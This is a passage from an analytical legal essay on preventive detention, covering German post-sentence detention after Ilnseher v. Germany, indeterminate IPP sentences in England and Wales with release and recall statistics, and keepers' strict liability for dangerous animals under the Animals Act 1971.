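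The German states spent more than €200 million building or equipping twelve detention centres. Detainees have larger rooms, usually with a kitchen unit and bathroom. If a centre does not provide enough care, a court can set a deadline of up to six months. If the centre misses it, the court must release the detainee under supervision. This gives the authorities a much stronger reason to provide treatment than a general promise would.

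The early results varied. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture visited in 2013 and was impressed by the new unit at Diez, but found the one at Freiburg still rather like a prison. At Freiburg, 48 of the 58 detainees were attending individual counselling and seven refused all therapy.

### Why Ilnseher's detention was not a penalty

In 1997 Daniel Ilnseher, aged 19, strangled a woman who was jogging on a forest path. A court found him fully responsible and sentenced him to ten years under the criminal law for young offenders, which did not then allow preventive detention. A law that came into force on 12 July 2008, just before his sentence ended, allowed courts to order such detention after the trial. A court ordered his detention in 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court quashed that order in 2011, and a regional court made a new one in 2012.

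By then he had told experts about violent fantasies he had hidden at his trial. They diagnosed sexual sadism. In June 2013 he moved to a new centre in a fenced compound on the grounds of Straubing prison. The centre had one psychiatrist and seven psychologists for up to 84 detainees. He refused therapy there for two years.

In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights examined Ilnseher's detention from June 2013 to September 2014 and found no violation. According to the Court's summary of the case, the judges voted fifteen to two on his right to liberty and fourteen to three on retrospective punishment.

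| Feature | M., a penalty | Ilnseher, not a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a conviction | Yes | Yes, though a court ordered it years later |
| German classification | Preventive measure | Preventive measure |
| Courts in charge | Criminal | Criminal |
| Mental disorder required | No | Yes |
| Place | Wing of an ordinary prison | New centre on prison grounds |
| Treatment | Little beyond what other long-term prisoners could get | Individual plan and specialist staff |
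| Time limit | None | None |

The ground for detention, the place and the treatment on offer had all changed. The court gave most weight to the new requirement of a mental disorder. It said that "ordinary" preventive detention, which does not aim to treat a disorder, is still a penalty even in the new centres. Better rooms and more therapists were therefore not enough by themselves to change that classification.

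But the disorder is a weak basis for holding Ilnseher as a patient. The regional court found that sexual sadism had caused the killing, yet the criminal court had held him fully responsible for it. The Strasbourg judges answered that what mattered was his condition in 2013, not in 1997, and that doctors had learned more about him since. This explains why the diagnosis changed, but not why a disorder that drove him to kill should have no effect on his guilt and then justify detaining him.

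A man can be both disordered and responsible if he has sadistic desires but understands that acting on them is wrong and is able to refrain. But then he has lost neither of the capacities in Corrado's table, and his disorder gives the state no special reason to detain him. The court in effect allowed a responsible man to be detained because he was also a patient.

Strasbourg Observers (2017) published the argument of the European Prison Litigation Network, which had intervened in Ilnseher's case. The network argued that the reformed detention was still a penalty, and that an earlier ruling to the contrary in the same case contradicted the judgment in M.'s case. In *Case of Ilnseher v. Germany Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sicilianos* (2018), Judge Linos-Alexandre Sicilianos accepts the detention under the right to liberty, mainly because conditions had improved so much, but disagrees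 with the majority's view that it was not a penalty. His position is easier to defend than the majority's, because a place can be suitable for treating someone even if the state is also punishing him there.

German law also covers cases like Terry Foucha's, in which a hospital finds that a patient has no illness to treat. Section 66b allows a court to move some such patients to preventive detention if they are still dangerous. In *2 BvR 2122/11* (2013), the Federal Constitutional Court overturned one of these transfers and sent the case back to the lower court. The rule lets the state keep holding some dangerous people whom Louisiana could not, but it also means that a patient who regains his sanity may be moved to another institution instead of being released.

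### People released despite bad forecasts

German courts have sometimes released people whom experts considered dangerous, for legal reasons that had little to do with safety. From 2004, prosecutors could request preventive detention near the end of an adult's prison sentence, but only if new evidence of danger had emerged. Courts often refused because the evidence was old. The criminologist Michael Alex followed people released in this way despite adverse forecasts, and the criminologist Jörg Kinzig followed repeat offenders after their release from preventive detention. In both studies, only a minority were later convicted of another serious offence.

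As with the *Baxstrom* patients, this is evidence that the state would have detained many people needlessly if it had followed the forecasts. But the groups were small, and the studies counted only crimes known to the authorities. Kinzig's subjects may also have been safer than those still detained, since a court could release someone early only if it thought he was ready.

Supervision after release also makes it harder to test whether a forecast of danger was right. German courts usually place released detainees under supervision, with instructions about where they live or whom they must report to, and the police watched some of those freed by the judgment in M.'s case around the clock. *Rückwirkungsverbot und Sicherungsverwahrung* (Elz, 2014) is useful here because it records where detainees affected by that judgment went on release and what instructions they received. If a man behaves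 well under supervision, that does not prove the forecast wrong, but it may show that the state did not need to lock him up. Whether it needed to is the more important question when deciding if detention is a last resort.

### Whether good conditions make detention fair

On 31 March 2017 Germany had 591 people in preventive detention, up from 415 ten years earlier, and 51,129 serving prison sentences. The reforms improved conditions in detention without making it rarer, but the increase does not show that judges order it more readily because conditions are better.

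The German government told the Strasbourg court that separating measures from punishments keeps prison sentences short, because judges do not have to add years when an offender is dangerous. The figures partly support this. In 2015 Germany had 2,471 prisoners serving ten years or more, compared with 16,511 in the United Kingdom, which has a smaller population. But Italy, which also has preventive detention, had 9,747. A separate measure can help limit punishment to what offenders deserve only if judges and legislators also want that limit.

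Paul Robinson objects that long American sentences are often preventive detention disguised as punishment. The German state instead admits that it is holding the detainee to protect other people, and the detainee can demand treatment and regular reviews.

None of this explains why the detainee should have to make the sacrifice. Better living conditions, such as a kitchen, do not justify detaining him, just as they would not make up for wrongful imprisonment. Merkel's *Incompatible Contrasts* discusses the conflict between detaining culpable offenders and the German principle that punishment may not exceed guilt. Calling the detention a measure rather than a punishment avoids breaking that principle, but the detainee still loses years that his guilt does not justify, along with the chance to decide against another crime.

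The most promising justification is Alec Walen's argument that an offender who repeatedly commits serious crimes loses some of his protection against preventive detention. This fits section 66, which usually requires earlier convictions, though a court can do without them if it is sentencing the offender for several serious crimes. It also explains why the state may not detain a dangerous man who has committed no crime. However, it makes the offender's past wrongs part of the reason for holding him, and in M.'s case the Strasbourg court treated the link to past convictions as a sign that the detention was punishment. If danger were the whole reason, the convictions would only be evidence of it, and the state could in principle detain him without them.

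Losing a protection because of past conduct is not always punishment. A man who repeatedly threatens people with his rifle may lose his gun licence simply because he can't be trusted with a gun. But he can live a full life without a rifle, and detention takes away much more. The longer and more complete the loss, the stronger the evidence should be that nothing milder would work. Germany's safeguards are valuable mainly because they force the state to keep producing that evidence.

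### Case B under section 66

Under German law, the fate of the robber in case B, who has announced that he will rob again, depends largely on what the court did when it sentenced him.

Under the usual rule in section 66, the court had to consider four conditions. His latest sentence must be at least two years. He must have received at least two earlier sentences of a year or more, and must already have spent at least two years in custody for the earlier crimes. He must also be dangerous because of a propensity to commit serious offences. Recent reforms limited the list of qualifying crimes, but it still includes robbery. His record probably meets the first three conditions, unless the earlier sentences were short or he spent more than five years at liberty between crimes.

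In BGH (2002), Germany's Federal Court of Justice defined propensity as an ingrained state that leads someone to offend repeatedly. The definition covers a person who is permanently determined to commit crimes. The robber fits this description well, and nobody has to show that he can't control himself. His settled decision to offend, which makes him responsible in Morse's view, is therefore part of the case for confining him.

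If the offender robs shop workers at knifepoint, the sentencing court should have found him dangerous enough for preventive detention and ordered it. If he usually grabs the money and runs, preventive detention would have been disproportionate. Before his sentence ends, another court must decide whether detention is still necessary, and his announcement would then count heavily against him. That court should still release him under supervision if this would adequately protect the shops. The European Court of Human Rights would classify his detention as a penalty, since he has no disorder to treat, but it would be lawful because the rule allowing it existed before his crime.

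If the sentencing court neither ordered preventive detention nor reserved the decision for later, his announcement comes too late to justify detaining him. For crimes committed since 2011, the legislature has abolished almost all preventive detention orders made after the trial, so he must be released, probably under supervision.

If the prisoner goes to one of the new centres, the staff can offer him job training, help with debts and a psychologist. But he has no illness to recover from, so he can leave only if he changes his mind about robbery and a court believes him. Convincing the court may be harder than changing his mind, because he told the prison staff so calmly what he intended to do.

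## Indeterminate public protection sentences in England and Wales

From 2005 to 2012, courts in England and Wales could use a single sentence, imprisonment for public protection (IPP), both to punish a dangerous offender and to keep him in custody afterwards. A German court does this with two orders, a prison term and detention to follow it. Under IPP, the offender first served a minimum term, the tariff, as punishment. He then stayed in prison until the Parole Board, which decides on release, was satisfied that he no longer needed to be held to protect the public.

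A dangerous man who is responsible for his actions can be punished but not committed, so the state must normally release him when his sentence ends. A sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) had no end date. It let England and Wales keep him in prison without the finding of disorder that Kansas required or the separate system of detention that Germany runs. Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but 2,271 people were still in prison under it in June 2026.

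### Who received the sentence

The Criminal Justice Act 2003 created the sentence for crimes committed from 4 April 2005. At first, a judge had to impose it on any adult who met three conditions:

1. He had committed a violent or sexual offence from a list in the Act, and that offence carried a maximum of at least ten years in prison.
2. There was a significant risk that he would cause death or serious injury, physical or psychological, by committing another offence on the list.
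3. His crime did not call for a life sentence.

According to HMPPS (2025), the prison and probation service for England and Wales, the government intended imprisonment for public protection (IPP) for high-risk offenders whose crimes were not serious enough to justify life imprisonment. An IPP prisoner could therefore spend the rest of their life in prison for a crime that did not justify a life sentence. Offenders under 18 received an equivalent sentence called detention for public protection.

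The Act also required judges to assume that an adult met the second condition, dangerousness, if he already had a conviction for any offence on the list, unless that assumption would be unreasonable. The list had more than 150 offences, including affray, which can mean no more than threatening someone in a way that would frighten a bystander. If a man with one conviction for affray at 19 committed a robbery at 30, the judge therefore had to start by assuming that he was dangerous.

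An earlier conviction makes another more likely, but it is poor evidence that the next crime will kill or seriously injure anyone. In *R v Lang* (2005), the Court of Appeal tried to separate the risk of reoffending from the risk of serious harm. It told judges that a significant risk is more than a mere possibility, and that many robberies create no significant risk of serious harm. This guidance helped careful judges, but they still had to start from the presumption of dangerousness.

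### From a short tariff to a lifelong licence

Suppose in 2006 a man with an old conviction for affray punches someone in the street and takes his phone. The judge does not find it unreasonable to presume that the man is dangerous.

1. The judge works out what fixed sentence the robbery would otherwise deserve, say three years.
2. She halves it, because a prisoner serving a fixed sentence of that length would leave prison at the halfway point. That gives 18 months.
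3. She takes off the three months he has already spent in custody awaiting trial, so his tariff is 15 months.
4. When the tariff ends, the Parole Board considers his case. He has not taken a course on controlling violence, because his prison doesn't run one. The Board has little evidence that he has changed and refuses to release him. He may wait up to two years for the next review.
5. He eventually moves to a prison that runs the course, completes it and spends time in an open prison. The Board releases him after he has served seven years.
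6. He now lives on licence, which means that he must obey conditions about matters such as where he lives and whom he reports to. The licence has no end date. Under the original rules, he can ask the Board to end it only after ten years, and until then the authorities can return him to prison if they think his risk has risen.

With a fixed sentence, the same man would have spent 18 months in custody and finished it after three years, but with the IPP sentence he is under the state's control for at least 17 years.

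Only the tariff was based on what the prisoner deserved. Any detention after it was preventive, but he served it in the same prison and under the same rules. English law had no counterpart to Germany's distance requirement, so when his tariff expired, the only change was that he could now ask to be released.

The release test also made uncertainty a reason to keep a prisoner in custody. The Parole Board had to be satisfied that he was safe enough to release, rather than that he was dangerous enough to hold, so he stayed in prison if it knew little about him.

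### More prisoners and too few courses

The government had expected the sentence to add about 900 people to the prison population, which badly underestimated its effect. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) counts the IPP prisoners who had never been released at the end of each June. There were 24 in 2005, 1,079 in 2006, 4,461 in 2008 and 6,078 in 2012. Courts passed 8,711 IPP sentences in total before abolition.

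Many of these prisoners had committed crimes that would normally have led to a short sentence. Some tariffs were under a year, and one was 28 days. Tariffs that short left prisons almost no time to assess a prisoner, put him through a course and write a report before his first review. Short tariffs were normally given for less serious crimes, so the people who had committed those crimes had the worst chance of being ready on time.

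Prisons did not have enough course places for the people the courts were sending them, and local prisons often ran no suitable courses. Prisoners waited for a transfer, then for an assessment, then for a place on a course. Meanwhile, the Parole Board kept asking for evidence that they could produce only with the prison service's help.

UKNIP's *Man jailed for 20 years after stealing friend’s Nokia phone* describes the case of Leroy Douglas, who was addicted to drugs and robbed a friend of a mobile phone in Cardiff. In December 2005 he received an IPP sentence with a tariff of two and a half years. He reportedly completed 36 courses. His family says that prisons moved him more than 30 times, which interrupted his programmes and sent him back to the end of queues. His supporters dispute a 2020 Parole Board review that cited a four-year robbery sentence as a sign that his offending had escalated.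 They say he was already serving a different sentence throughout that period. He was due to leave prison in October 2026, about 18 years after his tariff ended.

Most of this account comes from Douglas's side, and it doesn't give the Board's reasons for refusing him earlier. But if he could not show that he was safe by taking 36 courses, either the courses were a poor way to show it or something else was keeping him in prison.

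There is separate evidence that some courses were a poor way for prisoners to show they had become safer. In 2017 the Ministry of Justice evaluated its main prison programme for sexual offenders. About 10 per cent of the men who had taken it committed another sexual offence during the follow-up, compared with 8 per cent of similar men who had not. The difference is small and the comparison was not a randomised trial, so the programme may not have increased reoffending. But it had not made the men much safer, and IPP prisoners had waited years for places on it.

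Parliament narrowed the sentence in 2008 and dropped the presumption of danger. According to HMPPS, judges could now choose whether to impose the sentence, and could generally do so only if the tariff would be at least two years or the offender had a conviction for one of the more serious violent or sexual offences. The amendment did not help people who already had short tariffs. The number of never-released prisoners grew by 1,602 in the year to June 2008, by 779 in the following year, and by 22 in the year to June 2012. Some of that slowdown came from releases, but courts were also passing fewer of these sentences.

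### James, Wells and Lee

Brett James, Nicholas Wells and Jeffrey Lee all received IPP sentences in 2005. Their tariffs were all under two years, and Lee's was the shortest at nine months. Each man's tariff ended before he could take the courses his sentence plan required, and each stayed in prison.

The British courts agreed that the government had failed in its duty to provide the courses. But in 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the men's detention was still lawful, because Parliament had required them to be detained until the Board was satisfied, which it was not.

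In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It did not object to indeterminate sentences themselves, and accepted that a conviction could justify holding someone after his tariff if he was still dangerous. But it held that if danger was the only remaining reason to hold a prisoner, the state had to give him a real opportunity to become less dangerous. It therefore found the three men's detention arbitrary from the end of their tariffs until the prison service took steps to give them access to suitable courses.

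The government could fairly say that failing to offer James a course had not made him any safer, and that if he was dangerous, releasing him would have put other people at risk because of an administrative failure. But by then nobody knew how dangerous he was. A course was partly a treatment and partly a way of gathering evidence, and the state was relying on a lack of evidence that it had caused by not offering him one.

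The ruling gave prisoners less than it seemed to. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court accepted that the state owes these prisoners a reasonable opportunity to show they are safe, but held that those denied it are entitled to damages, not release. A German court must release a detainee if his centre misses a deadline for improving his care, whereas an English prisoner in the same position may receive a few hundred pounds and stay in prison. A government short of money may therefore find it cheaper to pay damages than to provide the opportunity.

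Some IPP prisoners are still not in the prison best suited to the needs in their sentence plans. HMPPS had acknowledged that this was true of 30 per cent of them, and it reported an improvement when it checked again in February 2025.

### Abolition for new offenders only

The Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 abolished the IPP sentence in December 2012. By then the government accepted that courts had used the sentence more widely than intended, often with short tariffs. But abolition applied only to people who had not yet been sentenced. Mayhew, in *Who should be released first from Britain’s overcrowded prisons?*, gives the example of Thomas White, who received an IPP sentence for robbing a man of a mobile phone in Manchester in 2012 and was still detained 14 years later. If the court had sentenced him a year later, it could not have given him an IPP sentence.

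The table shows how many people were in prison under the sentence. "Recalled" means the Parole Board had released them at least once and the authorities had returned them to prison.

| Date | Never released | Recalled | Total in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2015 | 4,614 | 426 | 5,040 |
| 30 June 2022 | 1,492 | 1,434 | 2,926 |
| 30 June 2023 | 1,312 | 1,597 | 2,909 |
| 30 June 2024 | 1,132 | 1,602 | 2,734 |
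| 30 June 2025 | 978 | about 1,500 | about 2,480 |
| 31 December 2025 | 924 | 1,464 | 2,388 |
| 31 March 2026 | 896 | 1,433 | 2,329 |
| 30 June 2026 | 856 | 1,415 | 2,271 |

The December 2025 figures are from Russell Webster's criminal justice site, the March recall figure is from the minister's letter in Beyond the Vote (2026), and the June 2026 figures are from the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). The number of never-released prisoners fell by about 12 per cent in the year to June 2026, and by 30 September 2026 it was 832. If it kept falling by about 12 per cent a year, about 500 people would still be waiting for their first release in June 2030, more than 17 years after abolition. These totals exclude people in secure hospitals, who numbered 233 at the end of 2024.

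According to the Law Gazette, the Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, told Parliament in September 2026 that 99 per cent of the never-released prisoners had served their tariffs, the terms their judges set as punishment. He said 80 per cent had served at least ten years beyond their tariffs.

In each of the last five years for which HMPPS gives figures, about 45 per cent of Parole Board hearings for never-released prisoners ended in a decision to release. HMPPS finds this encouraging because it believes the people still in prison increasingly pose the most complex and challenging risks. But many of them may be no more dangerous than the people released before them, and may simply have waited longer. We can't tell from the release rate which explanation is right, because the Board may also have become more willing to take risks.

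Some people should never have received an IPP sentence. Rozenberg (2026), in *Flaw in the IPP system*, describes the case of Niki Haycock, who was sentenced to IPP in April 2006 for offences that the IPP legislation did not cover. The Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026. By then he had spent over 20 years in prison, apart from a few months on licence, which was almost three times the longest sentence the judge could lawfully have passed. The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year* reported that the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had referred 25 IPP cases to the court in 2026 after a review. Such a mistake can do more harm in an IPP sentence than in a fixed one, because an IPP sentence has no set end date and Haycock's could have lasted until he died.

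### Despair and suicide

By 2024 about ninety people serving IPP sentences had killed themselves in prison. It is hard to say how many of these deaths the sentence caused, because prisoners in general have a high suicide rate and many IPP prisoners were already unwell when they arrived. But Norris connected some of the deaths with having no end to the sentence in sight, which is easy to believe. Unlike someone serving a four-year term, a prisoner past his tariff has no release date to count down to, and he may fail a review for reasons he cannot control and have to start waiting again.

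Indefinite detention can make a prisoner look more dangerous. If he loses hope, he may stop attending courses, take drugs or fight with staff, and the Parole Board will see all of that in his file. The Board may be right that he is a greater risk than he was ten years earlier, but the sentence may be part of the reason. The House of Commons Justice Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, heard a good deal of evidence about this for its 2022 report on the sentence.

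### Recall without a new crime

Officials can recall a released IPP prisoner to prison even if he has not committed another crime. In *Imprisonment for Public Protection*, a letter he wrote as prisons minister, Timpson (2025) gives two conditions for recall. Officials must judge that they can no longer manage the person safely on licence, and there must be evidence that his current behaviour was also present in the original offence.

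Suppose a man was drinking heavily when he committed a robbery in 2006. If he starts drinking heavily again in 2026, officials might reasonably see a warning sign. But many people drink heavily without robbing anyone, so his probation officer has to decide whether his drinking suggests he will rob again. With anyone else, the police would have to wait for an attempted robbery or some other crime before acting.

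The recorded reasons for recall in the year to March 2025 were as follows. One recall can have several reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Reason | Share of recalls |
|---|---|
| Did not comply with the licence | 86% |
| Facing a further criminal charge | 26% |
| Did not live where required | 22% |
| Drugs or alcohol | 13% |
| Did not keep in touch | 10% |
| Poor behaviour in relationships | 8% |
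| Other | 20% |

About three-quarters of recalls, then, had no recorded link with a new charge, and not everyone who is charged is convicted. Some breaches that lead to no charge are still serious. If a man seeks out his former victim and only stands outside her house once, he has broken no ordinary law, but his probation officer has good reason to act quickly. "Did not comply" is so broad a category that the figures can't show how many recalls were for breaches like this and how many were for missed appointments.

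Release after recall is slow for IPP prisoners, who usually have to satisfy the Parole Board again. People recalled on ordinary fixed sentences often return to the community after a set number of weeks. HMPPS reports that the average time recalled IPP prisoners spend in prison has broadly increased since 2021. In 2024 there were 602 releases of recalled IPP prisoners, the most in any year, but there were also 619 recalls.

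Since November 2024, officials have considered every newly recalled IPP prisoner for release without a Parole Board hearing. The monthly figures in Parallel Parliament's *Prisoners' Release* (2026) show only 28 releases by this route in its first six months.

Ministers have had more success in ending licences. The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 cut the wait before the Parole Board considers ending a licence from ten years after first release to three. If the Board leaves the licence in place, the licence now ends automatically once the person has spent two more years in the community without a recall. This automatic rule ended the sentences of 1,742 people on 1 November 2024. The number of people on licence fell from 3,018 at the end of 2023 to 1,376 a year later. The Sentencing Act 2026 brought the date forward again for some people. According to Westminster Brief's *Imprisonment for Public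 Protection* (2026), about 100 became eligible when that change took effect on 1 June.

The same source reports that recalls fell by 31 per cent in 2025, which the government presents as progress. That makes about 427 recalls, but from a much smaller group of people on licence. For every 100 people on licence at the start of the year, there were about 21 recalls in 2024 and about 31 in 2025. The rate may have risen without probation officers becoming stricter, because the people whose licences ended had already managed for years without a recall, and those still on licence were probably more likely to get into trouble. But the fall in the total is no evidence that officials have become more reluctant to recall people.

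### The dispute over resentencing

In September 2022 the Justice Committee recommended that Parliament pass a law to resentence everyone serving an IPP sentence. A court would give each person the sentence they would have received if IPP had never existed, and an expert group would advise on how to do this safely. The Conservative government refused in February 2023, and its Labour successor also refused. In July 2025 HMPPS repeated that resentencing would create an unacceptable risk to the public.

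The government argued that judges had lawfully passed these sentences on people they found to be dangerous, and that the Parole Board, which examines each person individually, was not yet satisfied that those still in prison were safe to release. It also argued that most of these prisoners had already served longer than any fixed sentence they would now receive, so resentencing would release them almost at once, many with no licence. Probation officers would then have no power to tell a man convicted of rape where he could live, or to recall him if he began following women.

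The first part is the weakest. Until 2008, many judges found offenders dangerous by relying partly on a presumption that Parliament then removed. Haycock's case shows that some of the sentences were also unlawful.

London Business News' *Fears as hundreds of sex offenders to be 'let loose'* quotes the Conservative politician Nick Timothy, who warned that ending the sentence could free up to 700 dangerous sex offenders whom the Parole Board had judged unsafe to release. Of the 700, 321 had been released and then recalled, so the Board had at some point judged them safe enough to leave. The other 379 had never been released, and they are more worrying. Even for them, a refusal means only that the Board was not satisfied that they were safe, not that it found they would offend again.

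Timothy is right that the group includes many people who did terrible things. Of the 978 never-released prisoners in June 2025, 42 per cent had committed sexual offences, 31 per cent violence against the person and 17 per cent robbery. Public discussion of IPP tends to concentrate on cases involving stolen phones, but a law written with Leroy Douglas in mind would also apply to these prisoners.

HMPPS states that fewer than 0.5 per cent of offenders under statutory supervision are convicted of a serious further offence, the official term for a grave crime committed during that supervision. This is the best-known figure on reoffending, but it is easy to misuse because most of the offenders it covers never received an IPP sentence, and many were never thought dangerous. People whom the Board has refused to release for 15 years may well pose a greater risk.

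If the state released all 2,271 people who were in prison in June 2026 and 0.5 per cent of them committed a serious further offence, there would be about 11 such crimes. If 5 per cent did, there would be about 114. These are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why neither side should rely on a general figure. At 5 per cent, keeping everyone in prison would mean detaining more than 2,100 people who would not have committed such a crime, while releasing everyone would lead to more than 100 victims. It therefore matters a great deal how well risk tools can separate the two groups, and they do so only moderately well.

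Supporters of resentencing have a stronger reply that doesn't depend on any forecast. A man who committed the same robbery in 2013 received a fixed sentence and was released when it ended, even if he was just as dangerous as Douglas. The state accepts that risk for everyone sentenced since abolition, and the date of a court hearing is a poor reason to treat someone else differently. The government could answer that it has found a few thousand people to be dangerous and should not ignore what it knows. But it also knows about dangerous people whose fixed sentences are ending, including some who, like the robber in case B, have said what they will do.

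The objection about unsupervised release is the most serious, but it applies to only one way of ending the sentence. In 2025 a panel convened by the Howard League for Penal Reform, a charity, and led by the former Lord Chief Justice Lord Thomas proposed another. The Parole Board would give each prisoner a release date within the next two years and state what had to happen first to make release safe. The prisoner would know when he was leaving, the prison and probation services would have a deadline for preparing him, and he would be supervised on licence after release. Timpson said that Lord Thomas's findings had contributed to changes in how officials handle recalls, but the government did not adopt the release dates.

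The panel's plan has a difficulty when someone is plainly still dangerous on his release date. The Board must then either release him or postpone the date, and if it can postpone dates freely, they will mean little. The plan would work best if the Board could postpone a date only on strong, recent evidence of a specific and grave danger. The state would then bear the burden of proof, as it should when a man has already served several times the sentence he deserved.

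On 30 August 2026 the government changed course when Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, promised to end IPP sentences before the next general election, although the rest of the announcement was about keeping other offenders in prison for longer (*Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes*). The Sentencing Act 2026 allows many people serving fixed sentences to leave earlier under what the government calls an earned progression model. The first of those releases was due on 1 October, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *Updated guide explains latest Sentencing Act changes* (2026). Norris (2026) had confirmed to MPs in August that the model did not apply to IPP prisoners. In the announcement, the government acknowledged that it was unfair for people who had served their tariffs many times over to stay in prison while serious criminals convicted recently could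 have their time cut.

Norris recruited two former ministers to help him, the Conservative Robert Buckland and Labour's David Blunkett. Blunkett, who had introduced the sentence as Home Secretary, told the House of Lords in 2021 that he had got it wrong, according to the Law Gazette. The Howard League welcomed the promise and said ministers must now prepare people for release.

The announcement did not specify a method. Ministers might choose resentencing, fixed release dates, or conversion to another kind of sentence, and each would treat the most dangerous prisoners differently. Any of the three would be better than the present law for people like the Cardiff phone robber, as long as they have somewhere to live and someone to report to. For a man who committed several rapes and has refused to discuss them for 20 years, longer preparation for release and close supervision afterwards would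 be easier to defend than immediately switching him to a fixed sentence that had already expired.

### Case B in 2006 and now

Suppose that the robber in case B robs a shop at knifepoint and that the crime deserves six years in prison.

In 2006 the judge would have had to presume that he was dangerous, because robbery was on the list and he had earlier convictions for it. If he had only grabbed the money and run, his lawyer would have had a good argument against the presumption under the guidance in *Lang*. With a knife involved, the judge could hardly have called it unreasonable, and would have imposed an IPP sentence with a tariff of three years, less any time spent in custody awaiting trial. After the tariff, the Board would have kept him in prison for as long as it believed his announcement.

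Courts now give many dangerous offenders an extended determinate sentence, which is a fixed prison term followed by a longer than usual period on licence. To impose it on the robber, a judge must find a significant risk of serious harm, which the law does not presume. His crime must also deserve at least four years in custody, unless he already has a conviction for one of the gravest offences on a separate list. The table assumes a prison term of six years, an extra licence period of four years and no time in custody before trial.

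| | IPP sentence, 2006 | Extended sentence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Presumption of danger** | Yes | No |
| **Earliest release** | After 3 years | After 4 years, if the Parole Board agrees |
| **Latest release** | No limit | After 6 years |
| **End of licence** | No fixed date, and he could apply only after 10 years on licence | 10 years after sentence |
| **Most that his announcement could add** | The rest of his life in prison | 2 years in prison |

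An extended sentence can still be severe. The robber could have left prison a year earlier under the old law if the Parole Board had judged him safe to release. According to the Ministry of Justice, 9,697 prisoners were serving extended sentences on 30 June 2026, which is more than the number of IPP sentences that courts ever passed. England still adds to a responsible person's sentence because he is dangerous, but it now sets the limit in advance.

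If the judge had not found him dangerous, he would have received an ordinary fixed sentence and would normally leave prison partway through it. Since 2022 the Justice Secretary has been able to refer such a prisoner to the Parole Board if the prisoner appears to have become a serious danger during his sentence. The robber's announcement might lead to a referral, particularly if he said he would use a knife. The Board could then keep him in prison, but only until the end of his full term.

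Under the extended sentence, he leaves prison after six years at the latest, even if he repeats his announcement on the morning of his release. For the next four years a probation officer can restrict where he goes, and officials can recall him if he starts watching shops. The sentence then ends, and the state must wait for him to commit or attempt another crime.

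## Controlling dangerous animals through their owners

Unlike the robber in case B, the dog in case D has an owner. Nobody can fairly blame a dog for biting, so Corrado's principles would allow only precautions against it. But the law treats the dog as somebody's property, not as a patient. The owner may keep, train or sell it, and has a duty to stop it hurting people. If the state wants to take the dog away, the right to object in court belongs to the owner.

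In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 gives dogs themselves some protection by making it a crime to cause an animal unnecessary suffering or to neglect its needs. However, the Act lets an owner have a healthy dog killed humanely, without any hearing for the dog.

After an attack, the state can punish the owner and take precautions against the dog. In 2024, two dogs mauled Esther Martin to death in Essex. Webb (2026), in *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny*, reports that a court jailed her son-in-law, Ashley Warren, for ten years because he owned one of them, and banned him for life from keeping dogs.

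### Animal trials and forfeited objects

Some medieval courts treated the animal itself as the offender. In 1386 a tribunal at Falaise, in France, ordered a sow maimed and hanged for killing a child. The European Review of Books' *The art of losing* recounts this case and others. The church excommunicated insects that destroyed crops, and the jurist Barthélemy Chassenée wrote a treatise on how to do it. As late as 1916, more than 2,500 people in Tennessee watched the hanging of Mary, an elephant that had killed her trainer. The sow received a trial, which a dangerous dog does not, but a court had no sensible way to decide whether a pig was guilty.

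English law had another method, which required no guilt. If an object or an animal caused someone's death, the Crown could claim it, or its value, as a "deodand". A farmer who had done nothing wrong could lose his cart. Railways made the rule expensive, and Parliament abolished it in 1846, the same year it gave the families of people killed through someone else's fault a right to compensation.

### Liability without fault

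The common law also made the keeper of a lion pay for any injury the lion caused, because the law presumed he knew lions were dangerous. The keeper of a dog was liable without fault only if he knew that his particular dog was vicious. He could learn this before it bit anyone, for instance by seeing it lunge at visitors, although people sometimes say the rule gave every dog one free bite. If he was careless, he could be liable in negligence even for a first bite.

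The *Animals Act 1971* replaced this rule in England and Wales. Section 2 separates dangerous species from all others. A species is dangerous if people in the British Islands do not commonly domesticate it and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. A tiger's keeper must pay for the harm it does even if he locked every gate and thought it was tame.

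The keeper of a dog, a horse or any other domestic animal must pay without fault only if three things are true:

1. The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
2. The danger came from characteristics that animals of its species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew about those characteristics.

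The keeper has a defence if the victim was wholly to blame or willingly accepted the risk, and usually if the victim was trespassing. A keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal, or the head of a household in which a child under 16 owns it. A keeper who abandons his dog remains its keeper until somebody else takes it on.

The wording about characteristics has caused the most trouble. One night in August 1996, something terrified three horses in a field in Devon. They broke through two fences and ran for about a mile, and one crashed into Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the owners, Andrew and Susan Henley, had not been negligent. Most horses would bolt if frightened badly enough, so the Henleys argued that their horse had no unusual characteristic. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords had to decide whether behaviour that is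 normal in a frightened horse could still make its keeper liable.

The judges decided by three to two that it could, according to Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses*. Horses bolt like this only in particular circumstances, and the Henleys knew that they do. Lord Nicholls, quoted in *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, gave the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. That danger comes from the cow's weight, which all cows have all the time, so the rule may not cover it.

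Lord Nicholls saw reasonable arguments on both sides and thought Parliament had to choose between them. People who choose to keep an animal they know can be dangerous should perhaps bear the cost, but one could also say that everyone must put up with the ordinary risks of common animals. The argument for making keepers pay seems stronger, because the Henleys chose to keep horses and could insure against accidents, whereas Mirvahedy was only driving home from work. Having to pay him did not mean they had done anything wrong.

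An MP introduced a bill to narrow the rule, telling the Commons that the ruling had upset the Act's "careful balance" (Hansard, 2008). The government also consulted on changes in 2009, but Parliament never changed the law (Mulheron, *Liability for Animals*, 2016). In 2012, the Court of Appeal called the Act's drafting "grotesque" (judgment published by The National Archives).

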